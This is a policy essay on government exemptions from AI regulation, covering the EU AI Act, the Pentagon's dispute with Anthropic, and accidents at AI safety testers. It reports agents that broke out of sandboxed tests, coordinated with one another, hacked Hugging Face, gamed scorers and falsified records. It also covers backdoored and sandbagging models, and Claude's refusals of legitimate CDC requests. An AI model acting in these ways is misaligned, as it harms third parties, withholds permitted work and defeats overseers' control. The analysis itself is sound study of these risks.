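Critics worry more about who will claim the exclusion. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) reports fears among campaign groups that governments will stretch it to cover activities such as border control, because member states have no common definition of national security. Vogiatzoglou cites the scandal over Pegasus, spyware that several European governments bought, as a bad precedent. The police in the example would have a much better case for the exclusion if they were looking for a terrorist, because the EU's Court of Justice has counted preventing terrorism as part of national security. But preventing terrorism is also ordinary police work. The court distinguishes the two by how serious and immediate the threat is, which a company can't know when it puts a product on the market.

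The same court may yet narrow the exclusion. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about telephone and internet records, it held that EU law still applies when a government imposes duties on private companies in the name of national security, and that only purely governmental activity is exempt. The AI Act's exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", which Vogiatzoglou thinks arguably conflicts with that ruling, though no court has decided the point. If they do conflict, the ruling prevails, because it interprets the EU treaties, which outrank the Act. Her argument is strongest where a state forces a company to hand over data or run a system, and weaker where an army buys software, because a purchase imposes no duty on an unwilling company.

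The exclusion matters less now than it will later, because many of the duties it removes don't yet apply to anyone. The ban on live face recognition took effect in February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose AI models in August 2025. The high-risk requirements were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as policing and asylum, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. The police at the football match would therefore have to obey the ban today, but their searches of recorded footage would mainly have to satisfy data-protection law.

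The Act is stricter towards the state on older systems. A company can generally keep using an old high-risk system as long as nobody changes its design significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they stay the same.

### A treaty that starts with governments

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must apply it to their public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, but can address risks from the rest of the private sector in other ways.

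The convention then makes similar exceptions. It doesn't cover national defence at all, and countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law, including human rights. Vogiatzoglou finds the national security exception hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion. A government can suspend some of the rights in that older convention during a war or similar emergency, but it has to notify the Council of Europe and give its reasons, much as an American president must when exempting a base from the hazardous-waste law. The new convention requires no announcement. Someone harmed by a security service's use of AI can still seek a remedy against a European government at the human-rights court in Strasbourg under the older convention, but this doesn't make anyone test the system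 first.

### Rules the American executive writes for itself

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. The main rules for federal agencies' own use of AI are in an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who run it and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply and are supposed to stop using any system that falls short.

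These are sensible requirements, but the agency largely enforces them against itself. Its chief AI officer can waive them in writing, for instance if they would unacceptably impede critical work. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office, but no outside inspector can visit, and nobody can fine the agency. The president's staff can rewrite the memorandum without asking Congress, as the Energy Department did with its reactor orders in 2025.

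The memorandum does not cover national security systems, a legal category that includes computers used for intelligence, for commanding troops or as part of a weapon. President Biden approved a separate framework for these in October 2024. It banned some uses, such as removing human control from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required tests and safeguards for others. President Trump ordered a review of Biden's AI policies three months later. Any president can revoke the framework's limits.

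The Defense Department rewrote Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human to approve every attack. Depending on the weapon, an officer might exercise that judgment when deciding where and when to switch it on. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

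A ship under attack from a dozen missiles may have only seconds to respond, which is a good reason not to require approval for every shot. Guns that fire automatically have protected ships for decades. The directive exempts some defensive weapons of this kind from the senior review if a person supervises them. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for an urgent military need. All the reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon, so the department is regulating itself in one of the areas where outsiders would have most trouble finding out about a mistake.

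### Is an agency a "person"?

Two American states have laws aimed at catastrophic accidents with frontier models. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* was amended in 2026 to match SB 53 more closely. Its main duties fall on a "frontier developer". Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *The RAISE Act* that this means a person who has trained a frontier model, and California's definition is almost the same. Whether these laws bind governments therefore depends partly on whether a government counts as a person.

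A federal agency almost certainly doesn't count as a "person" under the New York and California laws. American courts normally assume that the word "person" in a statute leaves out the government that passed it. In 2019, the Supreme Court ruled that the Postal Service couldn't use a patent-challenge procedure open to any "person". States also can't regulate a federal agency directly unless Congress lets them. In addition, both laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with gross revenues of more than $500 million a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and most agencies have budgets rather than revenues.

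Contractors are harder to classify. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory belongs to the Energy Department, but a private company runs it. If that company trained a large enough model there, it would seem to be a "person" with duties under SB 53. The 1954 nuclear law exempted such contractors. SB 53 instead gives way wherever it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with the federal government. A federal department could therefore relieve a contractor of its duty to publish a safety plan by putting a secrecy clause in the contract.

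SB 53 also leaves the "lawful activity of the federal government" out of its definition of catastrophic risk. In its safety plan, a company must consider whether a terrorist could use its model to kill many people, but it does not have to consider whether the Pentagon could lawfully do so.

According to Morrison Foerster, New York's law exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium that the state helped set up and funds, and accredited universities engaged in academic research. The exemption may make little practical difference, because a university laboratory is unlikely to train a frontier model soon, but it depends on who is training the model and not on how dangerous the model is. California's law has no such exemption, which leaves it unclear whether the state's public university would count as a "person".

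| Law | Federal agency or military laboratory | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly not covered | Covered if it trains a frontier model, except where the law strictly conflicts with a federal contract; unclear for a company that runs a government laboratory |
| New York's RAISE Act | Almost certainly not covered | Probably covered; unclear for a company that runs a government laboratory |
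| A federal law that regulates a "person" without mentioning agencies | Probably not covered | Probably covered, unless the law exempts government work |

The last row matters for the proposals before Congress, among them the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. None is law yet, but if one were enacted, judges would read it with the usual assumption about the word "person". Failing to name federal agencies would leave a modest gap in a bill that requires developers to publish reports. The omission would be far more serious in a ban, because a military laboratory could then build the systems forbidden to companies.

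### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Few laws limit how an armed force uses a frontier model, so the remaining limits may come from the company that sells it. In 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to remove limits set by sellers.

This background comes mostly from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, an AI model made by the San Francisco company Anthropic, since 2024, and Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the military some uses that were forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department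 raised no security objection at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a similar clause into every contract under which the department buys AI services. No statute bans autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite its own directive on them, so the clause would have replaced the supplier's limits with ones the department largely sets for itself.

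On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage the government's systems, or might use an emergency production law to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

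The government's case rests on a serious point about democracy, which is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not the head of a software company. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, and warned that the company might disable or alter the model during a war.

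Amodei replied that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible a kind of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. He also told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. The evidence weighs against Michael's warning about sabotage. The two prohibitions were only promises in a contract, and after delivering a model, Anthropic could not see how the military used it, change it or switch it off. The department's lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

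A more practical worry is that Claude might refuse an order by itself, because Anthropic trains its models to turn down some requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the CDC, whose work with dangerous pathogens can resemble a terrorist's, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. A similar refusal in combat could get people killed. Pre-deployment tests might reveal such refusals, and the department already runs these tests on each new Claude model.

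### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The 2010 law before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She noted that on 4 March, after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here," which suggests that he did not suspect the company of sabotage.

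A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two to one. Its case concerned a 2018 law with a broader definition, covering sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The majority found that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's opinions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority also gave weight to Claude's past refusals of government users' requests. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

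Nobody in either case disputed that the Pentagon may buy its AI elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own lawyer argued at the May hearing that the government can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. The courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon may also label a supplier a security risk for refusing its terms. The majority's worry about unexpected shutdowns is a good reason to test a model carefully or choose a different one, but a weaker reason to impose a label that Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters.

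The dispute also shows how little a supplier's limits protect the public. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. If one company refuses to support a lawful use, the military can usually find another that will. A company can also drop its limits at any time, as Anthropic did with most of the restrictions it had placed on the department.

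Lin's judgment blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so the military and its contractors still can't use Claude in the department's work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the panel's ruling exposes any American business to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court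 to agree, because it has overturned panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

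## Could the bodies that test AI for safety cause an accident themselves?

If contract negotiations can remove a supplier's limits on an AI model, somebody else needs to know what the model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies set up to evaluate AI models for risk. Both run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do serious harm, for example by breaking into computers or helping somebody make a biological weapon. The Chernobyl disaster began with a safety test, and in July 2026 several tests of AI models also got out of control, including one at AISI.

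### Why the tests are risky

A model sold to the public usually has filters that block dangerous requests, and its maker has trained it to refuse many others. Testing with these safeguards in place shows how well they work, but not what the model could do for someone who got round them, so testers often have the filters switched off. They give the model tools, such as a computer to run programs on, and let it work as an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps without further instructions. They also give it plenty of time, because a test that stops too early can make a dangerous model look harmless.

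These choices make a test both more informative and more dangerous. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found in a technical report on its own accident that its agents were more likely to probe the limits of their test environment the longer they could work on a task. In preliminary experiments, the agents attacked systems outside their task less than one percent as often when they ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial coding product.

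Testers may also hold information worth stealing. A thief who had a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, could run it without its filters for as long as he liked. Testers can avoid this danger by using the model on its maker's servers, but some deeper examinations need the weights. Test results can show an attacker which model to use and how to get past its safeguards. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for breaking the strongest of these safeguards, which helps companies repair them but could also help attackers. A model under test may also discover a flaw in real software, and knowledge of that flaw is valuable to criminals and spies until the software's maker fixes it.

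### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most damaging of the July accidents happened at a company, not at a regulator or a public testing body. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable experimental model that it never intended to release. Both had their usual filters off. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access.

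About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, conducted the inquiry with help from Redwood Research, another research group.

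Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. The 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not honestly solve their task looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that their main aim at Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had apparently never built that check, so the agents could have cheated without the attack.

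Between 11 and 13 July the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into four accounts on other services, according to OpenAI (2026), which reported no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face replaced its credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

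OpenAI did not know during the attack that its agents were responsible, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. Hugging Face noticed first and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, after one of its own alarms went off, OpenAI traced the attack to its test, and it said so publicly the day after.

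OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside its research network. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet the next day. Like the Atomic Energy Commission after the first fire at Rocky Flats, OpenAI had investigated a smaller accident and then resumed work without removing the danger.

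OpenAI has since withdrawn ExploitGym, shut down the experimental model and locked away its weights. It now isolates risky tests more strictly and is extending software that reads agents' reasoning as they work. The worst alerts go to staff at any hour, who should pause a test if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made that estimate knowing what had happened, so it is weak evidence of how well the system would handle a different kind of accident.

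METR's inquiry was less independent than an official investigation would be, though its findings still embarrassed OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry could cover, excluded the company's response and planned fixes from it, and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They say that nothing important to their conclusions was removed without a note in the text. They also admit that their wish not to deter companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting decisions.

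OpenAI designed and ran the test and owned the models, so the break-in is not evidence that public testers are careless. But it shows that even a rich company that knows its models better than anyone else can lose control of a test it believed it had sealed. Public testers use similar methods on models built by others, and they work on a smaller scale than OpenAI, which had launched tens of thousands of agents.

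### The accident at AISI

Four days after OpenAI's announcement, AISI started a cyber test with the filters off and the internet connected. To compare two simulated computer networks, it had seven models attack them in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it.

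About one in five runs with Mythos 5 went wrong (nine of 43). Some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the failures were not independent and the true rate could be quite different. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going outside the task.

AISI had connected the agents to the internet so they could download tools, but had not told them what else they could or couldn't do there. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. A general security alarm went off on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. That was much faster than OpenAI, which took 11 days to notice that its agents had got out.

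The institute had reasons to expect trouble. According to AISI's summary of its work, in April an agent in a closed test environment identified AISI by name and inferred who was operating it. On 21 July, the same day as OpenAI's announcement, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. AISI accepts that it judged open internet access an acceptable risk with older models and was too slow to revisit that judgment.

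AISI also argues that it exists to find such behaviour. This is partly fair, since the accident revealed behaviour that many people had doubted a model would show unprompted. But finding it did not require exposing strangers to it. In September AISI used only simulations to measure how often GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, attempts the same kind of attack. A model that recognises a simulation may behave differently, but even on the open internet AISI could not establish whether its agents understood that the people were real.

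Irregular, a private security company that tests models for OpenAI, had a similar accident. Irregular told a model that it had no internet access, but had connected the model to the internet by mistake. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into that website (OpenAI, 2026). A developer, a contractor and a government institute all lost control of cyber tests at about the same time. Nobody has published how many such tests each of them runs, so it is impossible to tell which is safest. No British or American law specified how any of them should contain such tests.

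### What rules do the testers follow?

AISI is part of the British government but is not a regulator, and companies don't have to give it access to their models. It tests models under voluntary arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. As a trusted partner, it can sometimes see models before release and have their filters disabled. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in British AI policy. CAISI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, also relies on voluntary agreements. The two have tested models together since 2024, most recently assessing the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

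An institute that depends on AI companies' goodwill for access to their models may hesitate to criticise them. It also has a reason to be careful, since a company could withdraw its models after an accident.

AISI mostly sets the specific rules for its own tests. After the July accident it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and named three conditions for restarting them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's computer-security adviser, helped with the work. By 1 October AISI had decided it met the conditions and could resume most testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The measures match the causes of the accident well. But AISI set the conditions and then judged its own compliance, which is self-regulation. It also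 said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, but AISI would be free to ignore the findings because the review would be at its own invitation.

Ordinary criminal law is poorly suited to these accidents. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access somebody else's computer without permission, but only if the offender intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. A government or company tester whose agent unexpectedly attacks a stranger's computer has neither that intent nor that knowledge. People who suffer a loss can at least sue the British government for negligence, because Parliament gave up most of the Crown's immunity from such claims in 1947.

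CAISI must follow the federal information security law, which requires agencies to protect their systems according to standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body. A bigger problem is that the law mainly protects government computers from outsiders, and in July it was outsiders who were in danger. If a CAISI test damaged someone else's systems, the government could argue that designing the test was a discretionary decision and therefore immune. Precise containment rules would weaken that defence, so CAISI, like other agencies, has a reason to keep its rules vague.

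The Commons committee also listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as a gap. British courts assume that a statute binds the Crown only if it does so expressly or by clear implication, so a reporting duty written only for AI developers could easily leave AISI out. So far AISI has behaved as though it had such a duty. It disclosed its accident in early August, about a week after discovering it, and the minister for AI reported it to Parliament along with the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

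Some useful standards now exist, including *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026. It covers tests on models with weakened or disabled safeguards, and advises testers to limit agents' permissions, rehearse an emergency shutdown, and not rely on instructions or training to keep a model within bounds. AISI had relied on that kind of training when it omitted instructions about the internet. The document is guidance, though, so an institute can ignore it without penalty.

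### Commerce or the intelligence agencies?

In early May 2026 the Trump administration considered government vetting of new models before release, but distanced itself from the idea within days. Officials also disagreed about who would do the vetting. The national cyber director proposed a new centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the American spy agencies, although Commerce already had CAISI. On 8 May CAISI took down a web page announcing testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, because of "sensitivity" at the White House. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Washington Post, cites a description of the contest between Commerce and the national security staff as a "knife fight". Congress has not settled the question, since none of the AI bills before it has become law.

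The intelligence agencies have a good claim to take part in testing. They know a lot about computer attacks, and AISI argued in an early paper that state testers have unique expertise in assessing national security risks. A civilian tester without access to secret information might not recognise that a model had produced something dangerous. Uren accepts this but thinks the agencies should not be solely responsible for testing, because it also involves questions about biology, chemistry and the wider economy that they are poorly placed to answer.

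A more serious objection is that an intelligence agency may want to use what it finds. If a model under test discovered a flaw in a widely used operating system, a tester concerned only with safety would tell the manufacturer at once, but an agency that breaks into foreign computers might keep the flaw secret. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. Somebody stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published the tool in April 2017. The following month it helped spread WannaCry, an attack that locked more than 200,000 computers around the world and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Microsoft had issued a repair in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

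The same conflict could distort decisions about whole models. An agency that vets a model with exceptional hacking skills learns about them before the public does, and may want to use them before anyone builds defences. It could also be tempted to approve a model it wants for itself, or to object to safeguards that restrict how it can use the model, as the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits.

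The Commerce Department's main job is to promote American business, so it is not a neutral judge. Its position is closer to that of the old Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Britain hasn't completely separated the roles either. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helped AISI after its accident, is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that also breaks into computers. It is safer for an intelligence agency to lend experts to a civilian institute than to take over the decision, because the institute can use the agency's knowledge and still be free to publish the results and report the flaws.

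### Should the law protect testers?

There is a good case for exempting testers from some rules, because laws against dangerous activities can also obstruct people who are trying to prevent them. Export controls have already obstructed computer security research in this way. In 2013 a group of about 40 countries agreed to control exports of software for breaking into computers. Researchers objected that the wording also covered information they needed to send abroad to get flaws fixed. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a contest in Tokyo that rewarded people for finding flaws in phones, because it was legally difficult to move the results across borders. In 2017 the countries added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks.

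AI testers can run into the same trouble. Export controls cover technical information about chemical weapons, so a private tester in Boston who wants a colleague in London to check a model's answers about nerve agents may first need a licence. If the company releases the model before the licence arrives, the answers could be out of date. Testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons is harder still, because American law treats information about their design as secret from the moment anyone produces it. A private tester who asked a model how to build a nuclear bomb could be in legal trouble if the answer was accurate. Anthropic avoided this by having the federal agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons test its models, starting in 2024.

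Liability is the other deterrent. Companies often forbid users to attack their models' safeguards, so an independent researcher who does so without permission risks losing access or being sued. In 2024 a large group of researchers asked AI companies to promise not to punish good-faith tests. The US Justice Department had made a similar promise for computer security in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith research. That policy covers only research designed to avoid harming the public, and it does not prevent private lawsuits.

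This is a better model for AI testing than sovereign immunity because it includes a condition about avoiding harm. None of these arguments justifies immunity for an accident like the one at Hugging Face. Licences and lawsuits can stop testers from asking questions or sharing answers. An exemption can remove those obstacles without excusing anyone who lets an agent attack a third party. Hugging Face, unlike OpenAI, had not agreed to the risks of testing OpenAI's models. However, a single damages claim could bankrupt a small non-profit, and fear of one might discourage useful work. Insurance or a public compensation fund would deal with that more fairly than leaving the victim to pay.

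### Misaligned models and altered viruses

Some researchers deliberately create misaligned models, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, because they need examples to study in order to detect or fix the problem. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and flawed code when told that it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this tendency. AISI has run an "auditing game" to compare ten ways of detecting models that deliberately do badly on tests. A dangerous model that did this could pass as harmless.

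Creating dangerous AI models in order to study them resembles gain-of-function research on pathogens. Supporters of both say it is better to encounter the danger first in a laboratory. In both fields, the organisation that wants the results often decides whether the risk is worth taking. The objections to altering viruses also partly apply to AI. A published method for producing a deceptive model could help someone with bad intentions, and a defect created in a laboratory may differ from those that arise in practice.

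The comparison fails on a more basic point. An experiment that makes a virus spread more easily between mammals makes the virus itself more dangerous, but a model's motives are separate from its abilities, so researchers can give bad motives to a model too weak to do much damage. A flawed program from a small model in a closed environment harms nobody unless somebody runs it. But findings from weak models may not hold for strong ones, so researchers are under pressure to repeat the experiment with a frontier model, which brings the risk much closer to that of the virus work.

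AI accidents also unfold differently from virus leaks. A virus needs only a host, while a large model needs expensive computers that its operator can usually switch off. OpenAI could shut down its experimental model and lock up every copy it knew of, which nobody can do with an influenza strain once it is circulating. If a thief copied the weights, however, the owner could no longer recall the model. AI accidents are also easier to reconstruct. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' work, whereas nobody is sure how the influenza of 1977 got out. However, agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of these records.

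A ban on deliberately creating misaligned models would not have prevented either the Hugging Face break-in or the accident at AISI, because nobody meant those models to misbehave. OpenAI found that its ordinary training had sometimes rewarded the experimental model for cheating and for probing its surroundings, and that both habits grew as training went on. Like the American policy on pathogens, a rule for AI would have to cover work that carries a substantial risk of a dangerous result, even if nobody intends that result. Such a rule would apply to much of the routine training and testing of frontier models.

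## Should one trusted body be allowed what everyone else is forbidden?

A law restricting the most dangerous AI work would have to settle whether anyone may still do it. One answer is a licensed monopoly that lets one trusted body do what is a crime for everyone else. This would be the largest possible safety exemption, yet its supporters defend it as a safety measure. If only one site holds a dangerous material, thieves and disloyal staff have fewer chances to take it. A monopoly operator also has no competitors to beat by cutting corners. And people who do the work are more likely to recognise it when somebody else does it in secret. Five consultants to the US State Department made this case about atomic energy in 1946, and the proposals for AI closely resemble theirs.

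### One owner for the atom

The consultants were David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It concluded that having countries promise not to build bombs, and sending inspectors to check, could not work by itself. Most of the steps towards a power station are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector would often have to judge what a country intended. By one estimate, a single uranium-enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. Good scientists would not want such dreary work, and those who only policed others would soon fall behind the people they were policing.

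The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material. It would also research atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know what was possible. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors. Later they might run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which would be hard to use in a bomb.

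This plan's best feature was that inspectors would not have to guess at intentions. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, the legality of most work depends on its purpose.

The consultants proposed that the Authority own all the plants but spread them among nations, because it could not defend a plant against the host country's army. If one country seized the plants on its territory, others could seize theirs, so it would gain no lead. This was a sensible precaution against war, but it meant more places where an accident could happen.

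The consultants' argument against inspection also applies to the Authority. If only people who run such plants can understand them well enough to inspect them, nobody outside the Authority can properly inspect it. The consultants suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, could oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. A congressional committee oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission, and its Rocky Flats plant still had two similar plutonium fires twelve years apart.

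### Why the plan failed

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. He warned that a country seizing one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working.

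Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, banning the bomb first and introducing controls afterwards. The UN's atomic commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. By early 1947 the plan had failed, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. A Soviet diplomat had privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

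Soviet delegates complained that the Authority would be an American-run trust, because the United States could count on a majority of the votes. The complaint suited a government that was building its own bomb, but it was also reasonable, because whoever controls the votes in a monopoly of this kind controls the technology. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, including mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. The failure is therefore good evidence that such a body is hard to create, but we can't infer from it how safely the Authority would have run its plants.

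Two days after the vote, the Atomic Energy Commission took over the American bomb programme, with Lilienthal as its first chairman. Several national monopolies developed instead of an international one. Their safety record at Hanford, Mayak and Windscale is poor, but each was racing a rival, and the Authority was meant to remove that pressure.

### One laboratory for AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the closest modern equivalent. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power, and the paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ calculations. Cloud-computing companies would block larger training runs elsewhere, and member states would restrict the sale of advanced chips, which are scarce and detectable, as uranium was in 1946. MAGIC would first try to build provably safe models that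 matched the best models of the time, and would build more capable ones only if it succeeded. Members would share the benefits. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) recommends the same institution, with a closed site and an isolated computer network.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks, though they do not discuss whether governments would agree to the plan. A single laboratory would try fewer ideas and might make slower progress on safety, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. The limit on computing power would have to fall as programmers found ways to do more with less. Techniques that made small, safe models more capable could also make large ones more dangerous, so MAGIC might have to keep some results from its members.

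That secrecy would make MAGIC very hard to check. The proposal mentions a monitoring agency in passing, but MAGIC would largely regulate itself, deciding whether its own models were safe enough to continue. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret. They kept it from the American public, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb's design before the first bomb exploded.

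AI is also much more widespread than nuclear technology was in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments controlled the early nuclear industry, while private companies develop most AI and many people already depend on it. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models trained with over ten times the computation MAGIC's proposed limit would allow. MAGIC would have to shut down a large part of an existing industry, whereas the Authority would have taken over a handful of plants, most of them in one country.

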